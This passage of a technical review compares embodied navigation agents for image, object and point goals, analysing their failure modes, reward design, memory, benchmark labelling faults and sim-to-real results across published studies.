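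The effects of changes in lighting or furniture are harder to assess. In scanned buildings, the simulator draws the goal picture and the current view from the same scan, so the lighting and furniture are the same in both. Zhu and colleagues say that their robot coped with changes in lighting and object layout, but they give no success rates, and the robot had trained in the test room. Bono and colleagues list training with different cameras and backgrounds as future work.

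### Searching before the views overlap

Even with perfect recognition and localisation, the modular system of Krantz and colleagues failed in 15.5% of episodes because it still had to explore the building and plan paths through it, and better matching does not help if the robot never sees the goal.

Some recent work leaves out exploration. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) reports 84% success for a real drone in an unfamiliar environment, but the drone's first view had to overlap partly with the goal picture. The result is good evidence that a network can steer from two overlapping pictures, but it isn't comparable with scores from tasks that begin in another room.

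Other systems add a planner. In *Think before Go* (2026), a vision-language model uses the goal picture and the current view to choose a short-term aim, which a network trained with rewards then carries out. In *World-in-World* (2025), agents use a world model to predict what they would see after several possible sequences of movements, then choose the sequence whose predicted views would be most informative for finding the goal. Such predictions can be slow, but *Efficient Image-Goal Navigation with Representative Latent World Model* (2025) cut planning time from about 55 seconds per step in an earlier system to 1.49 seconds by predicting compressed features.

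It is hard to tell from their scores which of these approaches works best, because they define success differently. *World-in-World* counts a success when the agent comes within 0.5 m of the goal, while the agent using the latent world model only has to come within 2 m, an area 16 times as large on open floor.

### Maps in an image-goal agent's memory

It is unclear whether anyone has decoded a map from an image-goal agent's recurrent memory. Monaci and colleagues decoded relative pose from the visual encoder, not from the memory. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation that is closer to a map, but their agent had no recurrent memory.

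The modular system of Krantz and colleagues builds a map from depth images and position readings. Its recognition has no memory, so it compares each new camera image with the goal picture separately and cannot combine two weak matches from different positions.

Monaci and colleagues varied the size of their pretrained agent's recurrent memory. With sliding off, replacing two layers of 128 units with one layer of 512 raised success only from 81.7% to 83.7%. The agent therefore doesn't seem to need much more memory, but this result doesn't show what it stores.

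A more informative experiment would let the agent see the goal area and then move the agent behind a wall, where its view no longer overlaps with the goal picture. If a decoder could still recover the goal's relative pose from the recurrent memory, the agent must have stored that pose and updated it as it moved. This would be hard for an ordinary image-goal agent, which has no position sensor.

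## How object-goal searches fail

An object search has roughly five stages, and each can fail. The agent explores until the target comes into view, detects it, commits to it by ending exploration, approaches it, and stops. An agent looking for a chair, for example, may keep revisiting the same rooms, overlook a visible chair, or mistake a stool for one. It may also detect the chair but keep exploring, get stuck on the way to it, or stop just outside the permitted zone.

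In the first two stages, the agent fails to locate the target. In the other three, the target has been in view, but the agent fails to reach it or stop there. Researchers have to examine individual episodes to tell these failures apart.

### What the PointNav recipe lacks

The DD-PPO agent, which almost never fails when given the goal's coordinates, succeeded in only 6.2% of ObjectNav episodes in the Habitat 2020 challenge, with an SPL of 2.1%. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to the need to explore.

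The agent had the same general design as the standard agent, with three changes. The first was that it received a version of its camera image with every pixel labelled by object category, and a number giving the share of the image that the target category fills. The labels were correct during training, but in the challenge a separate network, RedNet, predicted them.

The second change was a reward for exploring. The researchers divided each building into blocks 2.5 m on a side and paid the agent at every step

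r = 0.25 · 0.995ᵗ / v

where t is the number of steps since the start and v is the number of steps spent in the current block. Success earned 2.5, and each step cost 0.0001.

Third, they added six auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions the network must make during training. In one, it predicts which actions led from one view to a later view. In another, it predicts how many new blocks it will enter over the next 16 steps.

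The best version reached 24.5% success in the challenge's standard test. The best earlier result there was 17.9%, by the map-building system of Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues (2020), in *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration*. In the validation buildings, Ye and colleagues removed parts of a version that could not tilt its camera:

| Version | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
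| Complete | 34.4% | 9.6% |
| Without predicting new blocks | 32.4% | 8.7% |
| Without any auxiliary tasks | 30.4% | 6.6% |
| Without the target's share of the image | 20.3% | 4.1% |

The six auxiliary tasks together raise the success rate by 4 points, and the one number about the target raises it by 14. These tests don't vary the exploration reward, so they don't show how much it contributes.

Correct labels helped even more, raising the success rate of a version that could tilt its camera from 30.8% with predicted labels to 58.0% on 300 validation episodes.

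### Failures that remain with correct labels

Ye and colleagues watched this agent's 300 episodes with correct labels and sorted its 125 failures by hand. They plot the share of each category in a bar chart without giving exact figures, but describe the failures as diverse, with unsuccessful exploration only one part. The appendix to *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* adds numerical rules that agree with the hand labels more than 80% of the time:

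| Category | What happens | Rule | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Steady search without finding the target, including looking for a bed outdoors | No other rule applies | Explore |
| Loop | The agent keeps returning to the same places | Over 250 steps, under 50 collisions, a large share of the time in the same blocks | Explore |
| Plateau | It keeps hitting the same piece of debris | Over 50 collisions before it enters two new blocks | Explore |
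| Open | It explores an open area without objects | Over 10 blocks visited, under 10 collisions | Explore |
| Quit | It stops although nothing blocks its way | Under 250 steps, no other rule applies | Explore |
| Detection | The target is in view, but the agent does not get to it | Target fills at most 2–10% of the image | Detect |
| Commitment | It approaches the target and passes it | Target fills over 10% of the image and is within 1 m, in the first 200 steps | Commit |
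| Last mile | It gets stuck near the target | Target in view and within 1 m at the end | Approach |

Two further categories of failure come from faults in the building scans. In one, the agent sees the target through a crack in a wall, and in the other, the target has no valid place for the agent to stop.

The "detection" label is slightly misleading, because the agent's inputs included a correct measure of how much of the image the target filled. The agent did not act on this information, so these cases are closer to failures of commitment.

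The exploration reward probably explains why the agent walks past targets. Under the formula, spending ten steps in each of four new blocks at the start of an episode earns about 2.7, more than the success bonus. An agent that finds the target early therefore earns more by exploring first and stopping later, if it manages to return to the target.

To correct this, Ye and colleagues trained a second action layer on success alone and let it take over for the last fifth of training. SPL rose from 7.6% to 9.8%, but success fell from 30.8% to 26.6%. This agent failed 151 times in the hand-labelled episodes. It rarely passed its target but often quit early, and it did comparatively worse when the target was far away.

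The researchers trace the quitting to errors in the network's forecast of future reward. The agent was rewarded only for success, so the true value could never be negative, but in difficult episodes the forecast sometimes fell below zero. Ending the episode is worth zero, so stopping then had a higher estimated value than continuing.

### Memory during a search

An agent that keeps circling presumably has no usable record of where it has been. Linear decoders gave some support for this. They could roughly recover the largest view of the target so far, and did so better in the agent that rarely walked past the target. But they predicted room type worse than elapsed time alone did, and they recovered little about the time spent in one place or the distance to the goal.

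Ye and colleagues then examined how long the memory can hold information of any kind. Their agent has several recurrent networks, most of them tied to one auxiliary task. For each, they looked for fixed points, states that the network's update leaves almost unchanged. Near such a state, a small disturbance Δh develops as

Δhₜ₊₁ ≈ J Δhₜ

where J is a matrix. If J has an eigenvalue of 0.9, a disturbance in the corresponding direction shrinks to about a third in 10 steps. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, this takes about 100 steps. The number of slowly fading directions therefore gives a rough measure of how much the network can retain.

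The network that predicted new blocks had more such directions than networks without an auxiliary task, which makes sense because it must track places already visited. Most of the other auxiliary tasks reduced the number. Ye and colleagues suggest that the reduction limits overfitting by keeping the memory simple, but acknowledge that it conflicts with a searcher's need to remember its path. The analysis is indirect because it describes small disturbances near selected states, and they did not test whether agents with longer memories circle less.

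The researchers also noticed that agents able to tilt their cameras spent most of their steps looking at the floor, where they were unlikely to find objects such as televisions. Views of the floor change little from step to step, and the researchers suggest that the agents learned to avoid complicated images because these disturb their memory. The habit may have made the agents more vulnerable to RedNet's errors, because its labels were especially poor for views of the floor.

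### Keeping the record in a map

Chaplot and colleagues gave their system an explicit map, so it did not have to learn to remember where it had been. The map is a grid of 5 cm cells with separate layers for obstacles, explored space and each object category. The system labels the camera image with an object detector trained on ordinary photographs, then uses the depth reading to place the labels on the grid. Every 25 steps, a learned policy picks a spot on the map to explore, and a conventional planner finds the way there. As soon as anything is marked in the target's layer, the system heads for the marked location.

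In the Gibson buildings, SemExp succeeded in 54.4% of episodes. A similar system that always explored the nearest unseen area reached 40.3%, and the better of two end-to-end agents, which go directly from sensor readings to actions, reached 15.9%. The end-to-end agents were at a disadvantage because all the systems trained for only 10 million frames, compared with 2.5 billion steps for DD-PPO.

When the simulator supplied correct labels, success rose from 54.4% to 73.1%, so labelling errors had lowered it by about 19 points. The system still failed in about 27% of episodes, and in most of those it never found the target.

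SPL more than doubled, from 0.199 with predicted labels to 0.457 with correct ones. The average efficiency of successful trips works out at 0.37 and 0.63 respectively. False detections may explain much of the gap, since the system walks to anything it marks as the target, and a mistake lengthens the trip even if the system finds the real object later.

### Three systems in six homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compares a modular, a classical and an end-to-end system on a Stretch robot in six homes new to all three. Each system made 60 searches, each for one of six kinds of object, with a limit of 200 steps and 20 collisions per search. The modular system was that of Chaplot and colleagues. The classical system used the same map but always explored the nearest unseen area. The end-to-end system was a recurrent network.

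| System | Simulation | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The drop from 77% success in simulation to 23% in real homes compares two different networks. Gervet and colleagues first tested four end-to-end networks in one home, with ten searches each. The network that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten. They chose another for the six-home test because it had succeeded in three of its ten searches. That network had scored 48% in simulation, so its success rate fell from 48% to 23%.

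They attribute the fall to the difference between simulated and real images. A labelling network trained in simulation fell from 0.45 to 0.10 on a standard accuracy measure when applied to real photographs. The modular system used a detector trained on real photographs, and its exploration policy received only the map, which looks much the same in simulation and in reality. The end-to-end network processed the images directly, so unfamiliar images could affect every decision, and errors could build up over an episode.

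This explanation is plausible, but the systems also differed in other ways. The modular robot had a planner to avoid furniture and a map to avoid searching a room twice, and the end-to-end robot had neither. Apart from collisions, the end-to-end robot's typical failures were returning to the same places and detecting the target but not stopping nearby. The second failure had already occurred in simulation, so unfamiliar images can't be the whole cause. Testing an end-to-end agent that received only labelled images would help distinguish between the explanations, but Gervet and colleagues did not do this.

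The modular system failed for different reasons in real homes and in simulation. Five of its six failures in real homes came from the depth sensor, for instance when a mirror produced false readings or noise closed off a doorway on the map. In simulation, where depth was perfect, it failed in 18.6% of episodes. Labelling errors accounted for 10.1 percentage points, and badly scanned floors and passages for another 5.5. Labelling errors caused no failures in the real homes, because real furniture is easier to recognise than an imperfect scan of it.

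### Searching where objects usually are

Chaplot and colleagues tested whether their system had learned where to look for objects, the way a person looking for a toilet skips the kitchen. They replaced its exploration policy with one that ignored the target and simply tried to cover ground, and success fell from 54.4% to 45.0%. They conclude that the original policy had learned where objects tend to be.

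But the two policies were also trained with different rewards, one for getting closer to objects and the other for covering area. The first might have learned to favor furnished rooms over corridors, which helps with any target. A better test would give the policy the wrong category while the detector still looked for the right one. If performance did not drop, the policy's advantage would not depend on the target category.

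In the six homes, the modular system found six more objects than the classical one, a difference that could easily be chance with 60 searches each. Some newer agents gain little in training from learning where objects are usually found. *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained its agent to imitate a program that explores the same way for every target until the target comes into view. That program succeeded in 96% of episodes on the paper's corrected version of a standard benchmark. In the benchmark's buildings, 500 steps are usually enough for a thorough search, so knowing where objects belong mainly shortens the route.

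None of these experiments moved an object to an unusual place. Standard benchmark scores can't measure the effect of doing so, because Batra and colleagues recommended that test buildings have natural layouts and resemble the training buildings. Experimenters can move objects in AI2-THOR, so they could compare searches for the same kettle in a kitchen and in a bedroom. An agent that relies on typical locations should take much longer to find the kettle in the bedroom, while one that explores the nearest unseen area should be affected only by the distance. The detector might also miss the kettle in the bedroom if it uses the surroundings to recognise objects.

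### Reaching the target without stopping

Many recent agents start from a vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of images and text. Liu and colleagues trained one such model to navigate from camera images, and a second copy that also received correct text about what was in view and how far away a visible target was. They tested both on 3,000 episodes with target categories that had not been goals in training:

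| Outcome | Images only | With correct text |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,569 | 2,679 |
| Came within 0.25 m, then ran out of time | 536 | 139 |
| Came within 0.25 m, then stopped in the wrong place | 183 | 0 |
| Never came that close, stopped in the wrong place | 507 | 0 |
| Never came that close, ran out of time | 205 | 182 |

The agent that received only images came within 0.25 m of a valid stopping place in 76% of episodes but succeeded in 52%. Liu and colleagues emphasize the episodes in which it passed the target, which account for half of its failures. In another third of the failures, the agent stopped without ever having been near the target. Only 205 of the 1,431 failures were searches that ran out of time without getting close.

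The distances measure only the agent's position, so it may have passed some targets while facing the other way. Still, correct text raised success to 89%, which suggests that the main difficulties were recognising the target and judging its distance. A much smaller agent also failed to stop when Dwivedi and colleagues removed units linked to a nearby, visible target, though in that agent the failure appeared gradually.

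Outside such tests, a system has to produce the text itself. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model to do this and reached 69.6% on the corrected benchmark. They sorted the 703 failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Reported a target that was not in view | 241 |
| Underestimated the distance to a visible target | 183 |
| Ran out of time without getting close | 94 |
| Failed despite correct information | 90 |
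| Did not report a visible target | 62 |
| Other | 33 |

False detections are the largest group of failures, as they may well have been for the map-based system of 2020. They were also the largest group in an earlier count over 1,000 episodes. In that count, *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) attributes 68 failures to wrong detections (most often a bed mistaken for a sofa), 17 to getting trapped in narrow spaces, and 11 to going to the wrong floor.

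Other systems still fail mainly at exploration. In *EffiNav* (2026), about 45% of failures on the HM3D benchmark occurred after the agent had explored all the reachable space on its map without finding the target. On a benchmark with more varied categories, the share was about 25%, and confusion between categories played a larger part. An exhausted map does not always mean a poor search, since the agent may have overlooked the target, or the target may be on another floor. The system in *3DGSNav* (2026), for example, cannot change floors because it navigates on a flat map.

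### Correct stops that count as failures

Some recorded failures come from mistakes in the benchmark. *3DGSNav* describes episodes with the goal "chair" in which the simulator rejected wooden chairs and gaming chairs, or accepted the chairs in a kitchen but not those at a bar counter.

Liu and colleagues examined such faults systematically in HM3D-OVON, a benchmark with many object categories. Its labels don't follow a shared vocabulary, so an agent looking for a couch could fail by stopping at one labelled "sofa". Some objects had no label or the wrong one, which affected 23% of episodes. The researchers dropped those episodes and merged 2,408 labels into 540 classes. The program that their agents imitate succeeded in 72% of episodes under the original rules and 96% after the corrections. An agent that searched almost perfectly could therefore be scored as failing more than a quarter of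 the time.

The corrections also widened the lead of the correcting team's own system over the next best from 6.4 to 8.8 points, so an independent audit would be useful. The order of the six systems compared on that set did not change.

### General-purpose models as searchers

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, tested commercial multimodal models without any navigation training of their own. The models received colour images and chose simple movements, with no depth, position reading or map. One person did the same episodes through the same interface, 100 on each of three benchmarks. Figures in brackets also count stops with the target in view, even if the agent was not at an approved place:

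| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| HM3D, version 1 | 81% (94%) | 85% (97%) |
| HM3D, version 2 | 91% (95%) | 89% (93%) |
| Matterport3D | 66% (89%) | 71% (85%) |

With 100 episodes and one tester, the differences between model and human are too small to rank them. The scores also can't be compared with those from 2020, because Zhou and colleagues accepted a stop within 1 m of an approved viewpoint, while the 2020 challenge allowed only 0.1 m. They could not check whether the models had trained on these benchmarks. A person failed 29% of the Matterport3D episodes, so a score near 70% there may reflect the rules as much as the agent's ability.

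In 39 of 63 failures by another leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, the target was visible. Sixteen of the others were unfinished searches, five ended at a wrong object, two had unreachable targets, and one involved a disputed category. A model helped sort the failures, and there were no independent human checks. A visible target may still be across the room, so not all 39 are faults of the benchmark.

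Stronger models can also reduce missed detections. Liu and colleagues replaced their own perception model with GPT-6 Astra and gave both models the correct distances. Astra detected 95.9% of visible targets, compared with 77.9% for their model, and the success rate rose from 78.6% to 81.4%. The gain came mostly from small objects, but Astra took about nine times as long per step, even on its fastest service.

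On a physical robot, even such models still have difficulty approaching the target. Zhou and colleagues ran 31 informal trials of their minimal agent on a four-legged robot whose body extends well behind its camera. The robot sometimes turned too early and wedged its rear in a doorway. Its software reported the requested movement rather than the actual one, so when the robot turned less than intended, the model could continue on a wrong heading.

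## Direct comparisons across kinds of goal

The DD-PPO agent scored nearly perfectly on PointNav and very low on ObjectNav, but the gap can't show how much harder object goals are, because the tests also differed in their buildings, distances, sensors and stopping rules.

Details such as how collisions are treated can matter as much as the kind of goal. In *FloVerse*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a DD-PPO agent new point goals in Gibson buildings it had trained in, and it succeeded in only 18.3% of episodes. They note that DD-PPO had an SPL of 95.6% on the 2019 Habitat challenge's validation episodes. They blame the drop mainly on their stricter collision rule, which ends an episode after 15 collisions.

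A few studies hold more of these conditions constant.

### The same damage to two agents

In *ROBUSTNAV*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) trained PointNav and ObjectNav agents of similar design in RoboTHOR's simulated apartments. They then interfered with the agents' cameras or movements in unfamiliar apartments. Both agents had 300 steps per episode, and the shortest routes were under 10 m. Only the PointNav agent had GPS+Compass.

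These are the results for agents with only a colour camera, with each camera fault at its most severe level where the level could vary:

| Disturbance | PointNav success | ObjectNav success | Share of PointNav success kept | Share of ObjectNav success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 31.1% | – | – |
| Low light | 94.4% | 10.8% | 95% | 35% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 7.2% | 83% | 23% |
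| Out of focus | 75.9% | 5.0% | 77% | 16% |
| Half the field of view | 42.5% | 9.8% | 43% | 31% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 33.6% | 6.8% | 34% | 22% |
| Drift to one side | 95.7% | 29.7% | 97% | 96% |
| One turn action disabled | 20.6% | 4.2% | 21% | 14% |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the decline in ObjectNav as more gradual, partly because success was low to begin with. Dirt on the lens lowered the point-goal agent's success rate by 65 percentage points and the object-goal agent's by 24. But the object-goal agent's success rate was only 31% without camera faults, and it lost a larger share of its successes than the point-goal agent did under every camera fault.

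The point-goal agent's intact goal sensor explains much of the difference. The agent can use that sensor to find the goal and decide when to stop, so it needs its camera mainly to get round obstacles. The object-goal agent relies on its camera for all three tasks.

To measure the effect on stopping, the researchers ended episodes automatically when the goal was in range. This made a significant difference only in ObjectNav, where it raised success by 7.1 points, to about 38%, with no disturbance, and by 13.9 points, to about 18%, when the camera was out of focus and the agent drifted. Even with automatic stopping, the disturbances cut the object-goal agent's success rate by about half, so they must also have made the agent worse at finding the target.

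Poor object recognition probably isn't the whole explanation either. A cracked lens lowered the accuracy of the kind of vision network the agents used from 70% to 58% in classifying ordinary photographs, but it cut object-goal success by more than three quarters.

Accurate coordinates only partly protect an agent from damaged images. With dirt on the lens, the point-goal agent succeeded far less often than the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues, which reached 95.1% of their goals. The blind agents had more steps and navigated different buildings, but this suggests that misleading images can be worse than none for an agent that has learned to rely on them. A point-goal agent with an additional, undamaged depth camera still succeeded in 98.9% of episodes. The corresponding object-goal agent's success rate fell from 35.6% to 21.1%, probably because depth readings show where the walls are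 but are less useful for recognising a target.

When one of its turn actions was disabled, the point-goal agent failed in about four-fifths of episodes, even though its sensor still gave it the correct direction. An agent that can't turn left can still face left by turning right several times, but this one had presumably never learned to do that.

Drift hardly affected either agent. The point-goal agent had a sensor that measured its true movement, which the agents without GPS+Compass in the earlier tests lacked. The experiment therefore compares the agents' inputs more than their internal representations. A fairer test would also corrupt the point-goal agent's coordinates, or give the object-goal agent a position sensor.

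### Swapping the goal encoder

If a network represents different kinds of goal in the same way, it should be able to learn with one kind and then use another. Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman (2022) tested this in *Zero Experience Required* with an agent trained on image goals for 500 million frames.

They froze its image-goal encoder and trained a second encoder to convert a category name into a similar list of numbers. If f(x) is the list for picture x and q(n) is the list for name n, the training minimises

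1 − cos(f(x), q(n)) when the picture shows the named object

max(0, cos(f(x), q(n))) when it does not

Here cos is 1 if the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The training moves the vector for "chair" towards those for pictures of chairs and away from those for other pictures. It used 14,000 pictures with automatically generated labels and required no navigation.

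The researchers then swapped the encoders, so that the agent received a name in place of a picture. They did the same for sketches, sounds, room names and edge drawings, which show only the outlines in a view. The table compares these agents with two others that trained on each new task for up to 20 million steps:

| New goal | Swapped encoder, no training on the new task | Trained from scratch | Swapped encoder, then trained | Point-goal agent, then trained |
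|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object name | 11.3% | 8.0% | 21.9% | 13.9% |
| Object sketch | 11.4% | 6.7% | 22.0% | 13.6% |
| Object sound | 4.4% | 6.6% | 18.0% | 12.9% |
| Room name | 11.2% | 8.9% | 27.9% | 13.9% |
| Edge drawing of a view | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 1.7% |

The original agent had reached 29.2% of its image goals. With object names, the success rate was only 11.3%, but the agent had never received a name during navigation training. Some of these successes could come from wandering and stopping near furniture, whatever the goal. Giving the agent the vector for the wrong object would show how many.

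The last two columns compare training on image goals with training on point goals, using the same source data. Al-Halah and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on image goals transfers better to other search tasks. This is plausible, because a point-goal agent gets little practice at searching for something in an unknown location. But the image-goal agent also kept a matching goal encoder, while the point-goal agent kept only its visual encoder and policy, so the advantage may not come entirely from the kind of goal.

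In *ZSON*, Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on image goals and then gave it object goals. They encoded each goal picture with CLIP, whose image and text encoders produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption. After the agent had learned to navigate to these pictures in 800 unlabelled buildings, they replaced the picture's vector with the vector for a word such as "chair".

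This agent reached 36.9% of image goals and 31.3% of object goals in Gibson buildings, while Al-Halah and colleagues' agent reached 11.3% of object goals. Majumdar and colleagues argue that an image-goal encoder trained from scratch may learn only to match visual patterns, while CLIP's vectors contain information about what objects are.

The paper's comparison suggests this explains only a small part of the gain. With the same type of small vision network and the same training buildings as the earlier agent, the CLIP version reached 15.3% of object goals. The other 16 percentage points came from a better vision network and more varied training buildings.

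In the same experiments, training in the 800 buildings instead of 72 raised object-goal success from 24.7% to 31.3% but lowered image-goal success from 37.8% to 36.9%. The researchers used object-goal scores to choose which saved version of each agent to test, which may explain the small decline. Still, more varied training clearly helped much more with object goals than with image goals.

One reason may be that CLIP compresses a picture into a single vector that describes its contents but is less likely to preserve fine detail. This description is enough to find a chair, but reaching the exact place where a picture was taken requires the detailed matching described earlier. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that losing detail could make image-goal navigation harder.

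In another test, only the wording of the goal changed. From the same starting point, the agent went to the bathroom when asked for a "bathroom sink" and to the kitchen when asked for a "kitchen sink". The paper shows only five runs per instruction, but the wording evidently affected where the agent searched.

These studies show that one policy can use both names and pictures if their vectors are similar enough. They don't show that the policy developed a shared code, because the researchers made the vectors similar before giving them to the policy. The agent's memory could also represent a chair's location differently depending on whether the goal was a name or a picture. To test this, researchers could train a decoder only on image-goal episodes to read the direction of a target the agent has seen from its memory, and then apply the decoder to object-name episodes.

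Coordinates do not fit into this scheme, because no picture or caption consistently matches them.

### Several goals in one building

*GOAT-Bench* (Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent five to ten goals in succession without returning it to the start. Each goal is an object category, a picture of a particular object or a written description of one. The agent is allowed 500 actions per goal and must stop within 1 m of the object. Every agent had colour and depth cameras and GPS+Compass.

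They compared three main systems:

- **Separate networks**, one for each kind of goal. The image-goal network used CroCo-v2, a vision network pretrained to relate two views of the same scene. No memory passed from one goal to the next.
- **A single network** that encoded every goal with CLIP and kept its hidden state between goals.
- **A map-based system**, which stored the positions and pictures of objects it had seen. It matched goal pictures to stored ones point by point.

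Huang and colleagues list the scores for two kinds of goal, using object categories that the agents had met in training:

| System | Image success | Image SPL | Category success | Category SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 42.2% | 18.0% | 25.8% | 17.0% |
| Single network | 11.7% | 7.3% | 25.7% | 13.7% |
| Map-based system | 27.9% | 19.5% | 29.4% | 17.0% |

The two systems had almost identical success with object categories, but the separate networks did better with image goals than with categories, and the single network did worse. So neither kind of goal is always harder, even in the same buildings and under the same stopping rule.

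Khanna and colleagues attribute the single network's trouble with image goals partly to CLIP, which they think captures too little about individual objects. The table alone doesn't establish this, because the two systems also differed in training and memory. However, separately trained image-goal networks did worse with CLIP than with CroCo-v2. The explanation also fits CLIP's success in *ZSON*, where an agent sent to find a chair could go to any chair.

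Poor perception reduced success on both kinds of goal. Giving the map-based system correct object labels raised its success across all goals from 26.3% to 56.7%, which is consistent with the labelling errors reported in earlier object-search studies.

The researchers then tested how much memory helped by erasing it after each goal. The map-based system's SPL fell from 17.6% to 9.4%, and its success from 26.4% to 21.2%. The single network's SPL fell only from 9.4% to 9.0%, and its success from 16.8% to 14.9%. Khanna and colleagues had kept the network's hidden state between goals because of the maps found in blind agents, but they conclude that the hidden state stored little useful information about the building. They often saw the network keep exploring when its new goal was an object it had already passed.

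Another of their results seems to contradict this. Over successive goals, the single network's SPL rose from 5.6% to 10.6% and its success rate from 10.6% to 20.0%, which they take as a sign that memory matters. But erasing the network's memory returns it to its state at the start of an episode. If memory had caused the improvement, erasing it should have brought the average SPL close to 5.6%, but it stayed at 9.0%. Later goals may have been easier, perhaps because the agent was already closer to them.

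The map-based system gives clearer evidence. Its SPL rose from 12.4% to 18.7% over the first three goals, and erasing the map roughly halved its average SPL. But its designers built in the map, so this doesn't show that a trained network would form one. The single network trained for only 500 million steps, a quarter as many as the blind agents, and longer training might have taught it to use its memory better.

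### Turning every goal into a place

A system with an explicit map can convert names and pictures into coordinates. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, BSC-Nav, in *From reactive to cognitive*. As it explores, it stores a three-dimensional grid of visual features and a list of recognised objects with their positions.

The system looks up a simple category in the list and compares a goal picture with the grid. For a detailed description, it generates a picture of what the object might look like, then searches the grid for similar features. Each method produces possible locations, which the system visits in an order based on their distance and how well they match. A multimodal language model checks whether the system has reached the goal.

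In simulated HM3D buildings, BSC-Nav reached 78.5% of category goals and 71.4% of picture goals. The researchers also tested it on a robot in a two-storey space, running 25 trials across five targets for each of three kinds of goal. Judging by the success rates they give for each target, the robot reached pictured objects in 23 or 24 trials, and categories and described objects in 19 to 22 trials each. The success rate for pictures was slightly lower than for categories in simulation and slightly higher on the robot, but the robot trials used too few targets to establish a difference.

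Ruan and colleagues credit the structured memory for BSC-Nav's lead over other systems, but those systems also differed from it in how they recognised goals and planned routes. The efficiency scores are also harder to compare if BSC-Nav explored the building before the episode began, because an agent without a map has to search during the episode.

*Memory Over Maps* (2026) describes a system that converts an object goal into a point goal. It locates the object in three dimensions and passes its relative distance and direction to an existing DD-PPO point-goal agent. The system prevents the agent from stopping if too little of the object is visible. It also clears the agent's memory whenever the goal coordinates change, so the point-goal network has no continuous record of the search.

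### One model for points, categories and pictures

Recent models combine the kinds of goal in different ways. *ABot-N1* (2026) writes goals as language instructions, including the coordinates of point goals. *WAM-Nav* (2026) uses separate encoders for pictures and coordinates, then converts their outputs to a common format. Both designs let one network accept several kinds of goal, but they don't determine whether its later layers represent those goals in the same way.

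Huang and colleagues tested the effect of sharing a network more directly. Their model receives a floor plan, camera and depth images, its own position, and one of the three kinds of goal. They also trained a version for each kind of goal alone, and a shared version without the floor plan:

| Version | Point success | Image success | Category success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of goal, with floor plan | 42.1% | 25.4% | 24.3% |
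| All three, with floor plan | 42.0% | 28.9% | 28.6% |
| All three, without floor plan | 25.8% | 22.6% | 20.9% |

Joint training improved results on image and category goals but made almost no difference on point goals. Huang and colleagues infer that spatial knowledge from PointNav carries over to the other tasks. But the extra data in joint training could also explain the gains. Only 65,700 of the 216,300 training routes had image and category goals, so the single-goal models for those tasks trained on fewer than a third as many routes as the joint model. Training all the models on the same number of routes would separate the two explanations.

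The point-goal scores also include Gibson buildings, while the scores for the other kinds of goal come only from HM3D. In HM3D alone, the joint model reached 38.1% of point goals, which narrows the gap between point goals and the other kinds.

The floor plan helped most with point goals, raising the success rate by 16 percentage points, compared with 6 for pictures and 8 for categories. Without it, the model's point-goal SPL was 25.6%, almost equal to its success rate of 25.8%. Its successful routes were therefore nearly as short as possible, which suggests that it mostly succeeded when the way to the goal was fairly direct. With the floor plan, its successful routes were less efficient on average, probably because it completed some that required a detour.

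In these tests, the software moved the agent back after a collision and turned it towards the goal. The description mentions no exception for image and category goals, whose direction the agent is supposed to find for itself. If the rule applied to them too, each collision gave the agent a hint about the goal's direction, which may have helped it reach those goals.

*AirPlayground* (2026) controls the routes more strictly, though with simulated drones. It uses the same starting positions, targets and scenes for point goals and image goals. The image goals were a series of views along a planned route, starting 0.5 m from the drone and spaced 0.5 m apart, so they supplied information about the way round obstacles that the coordinates did not. Even so, four of the seven policies tested succeeded more often with coordinates, while three succeeded more often with images.
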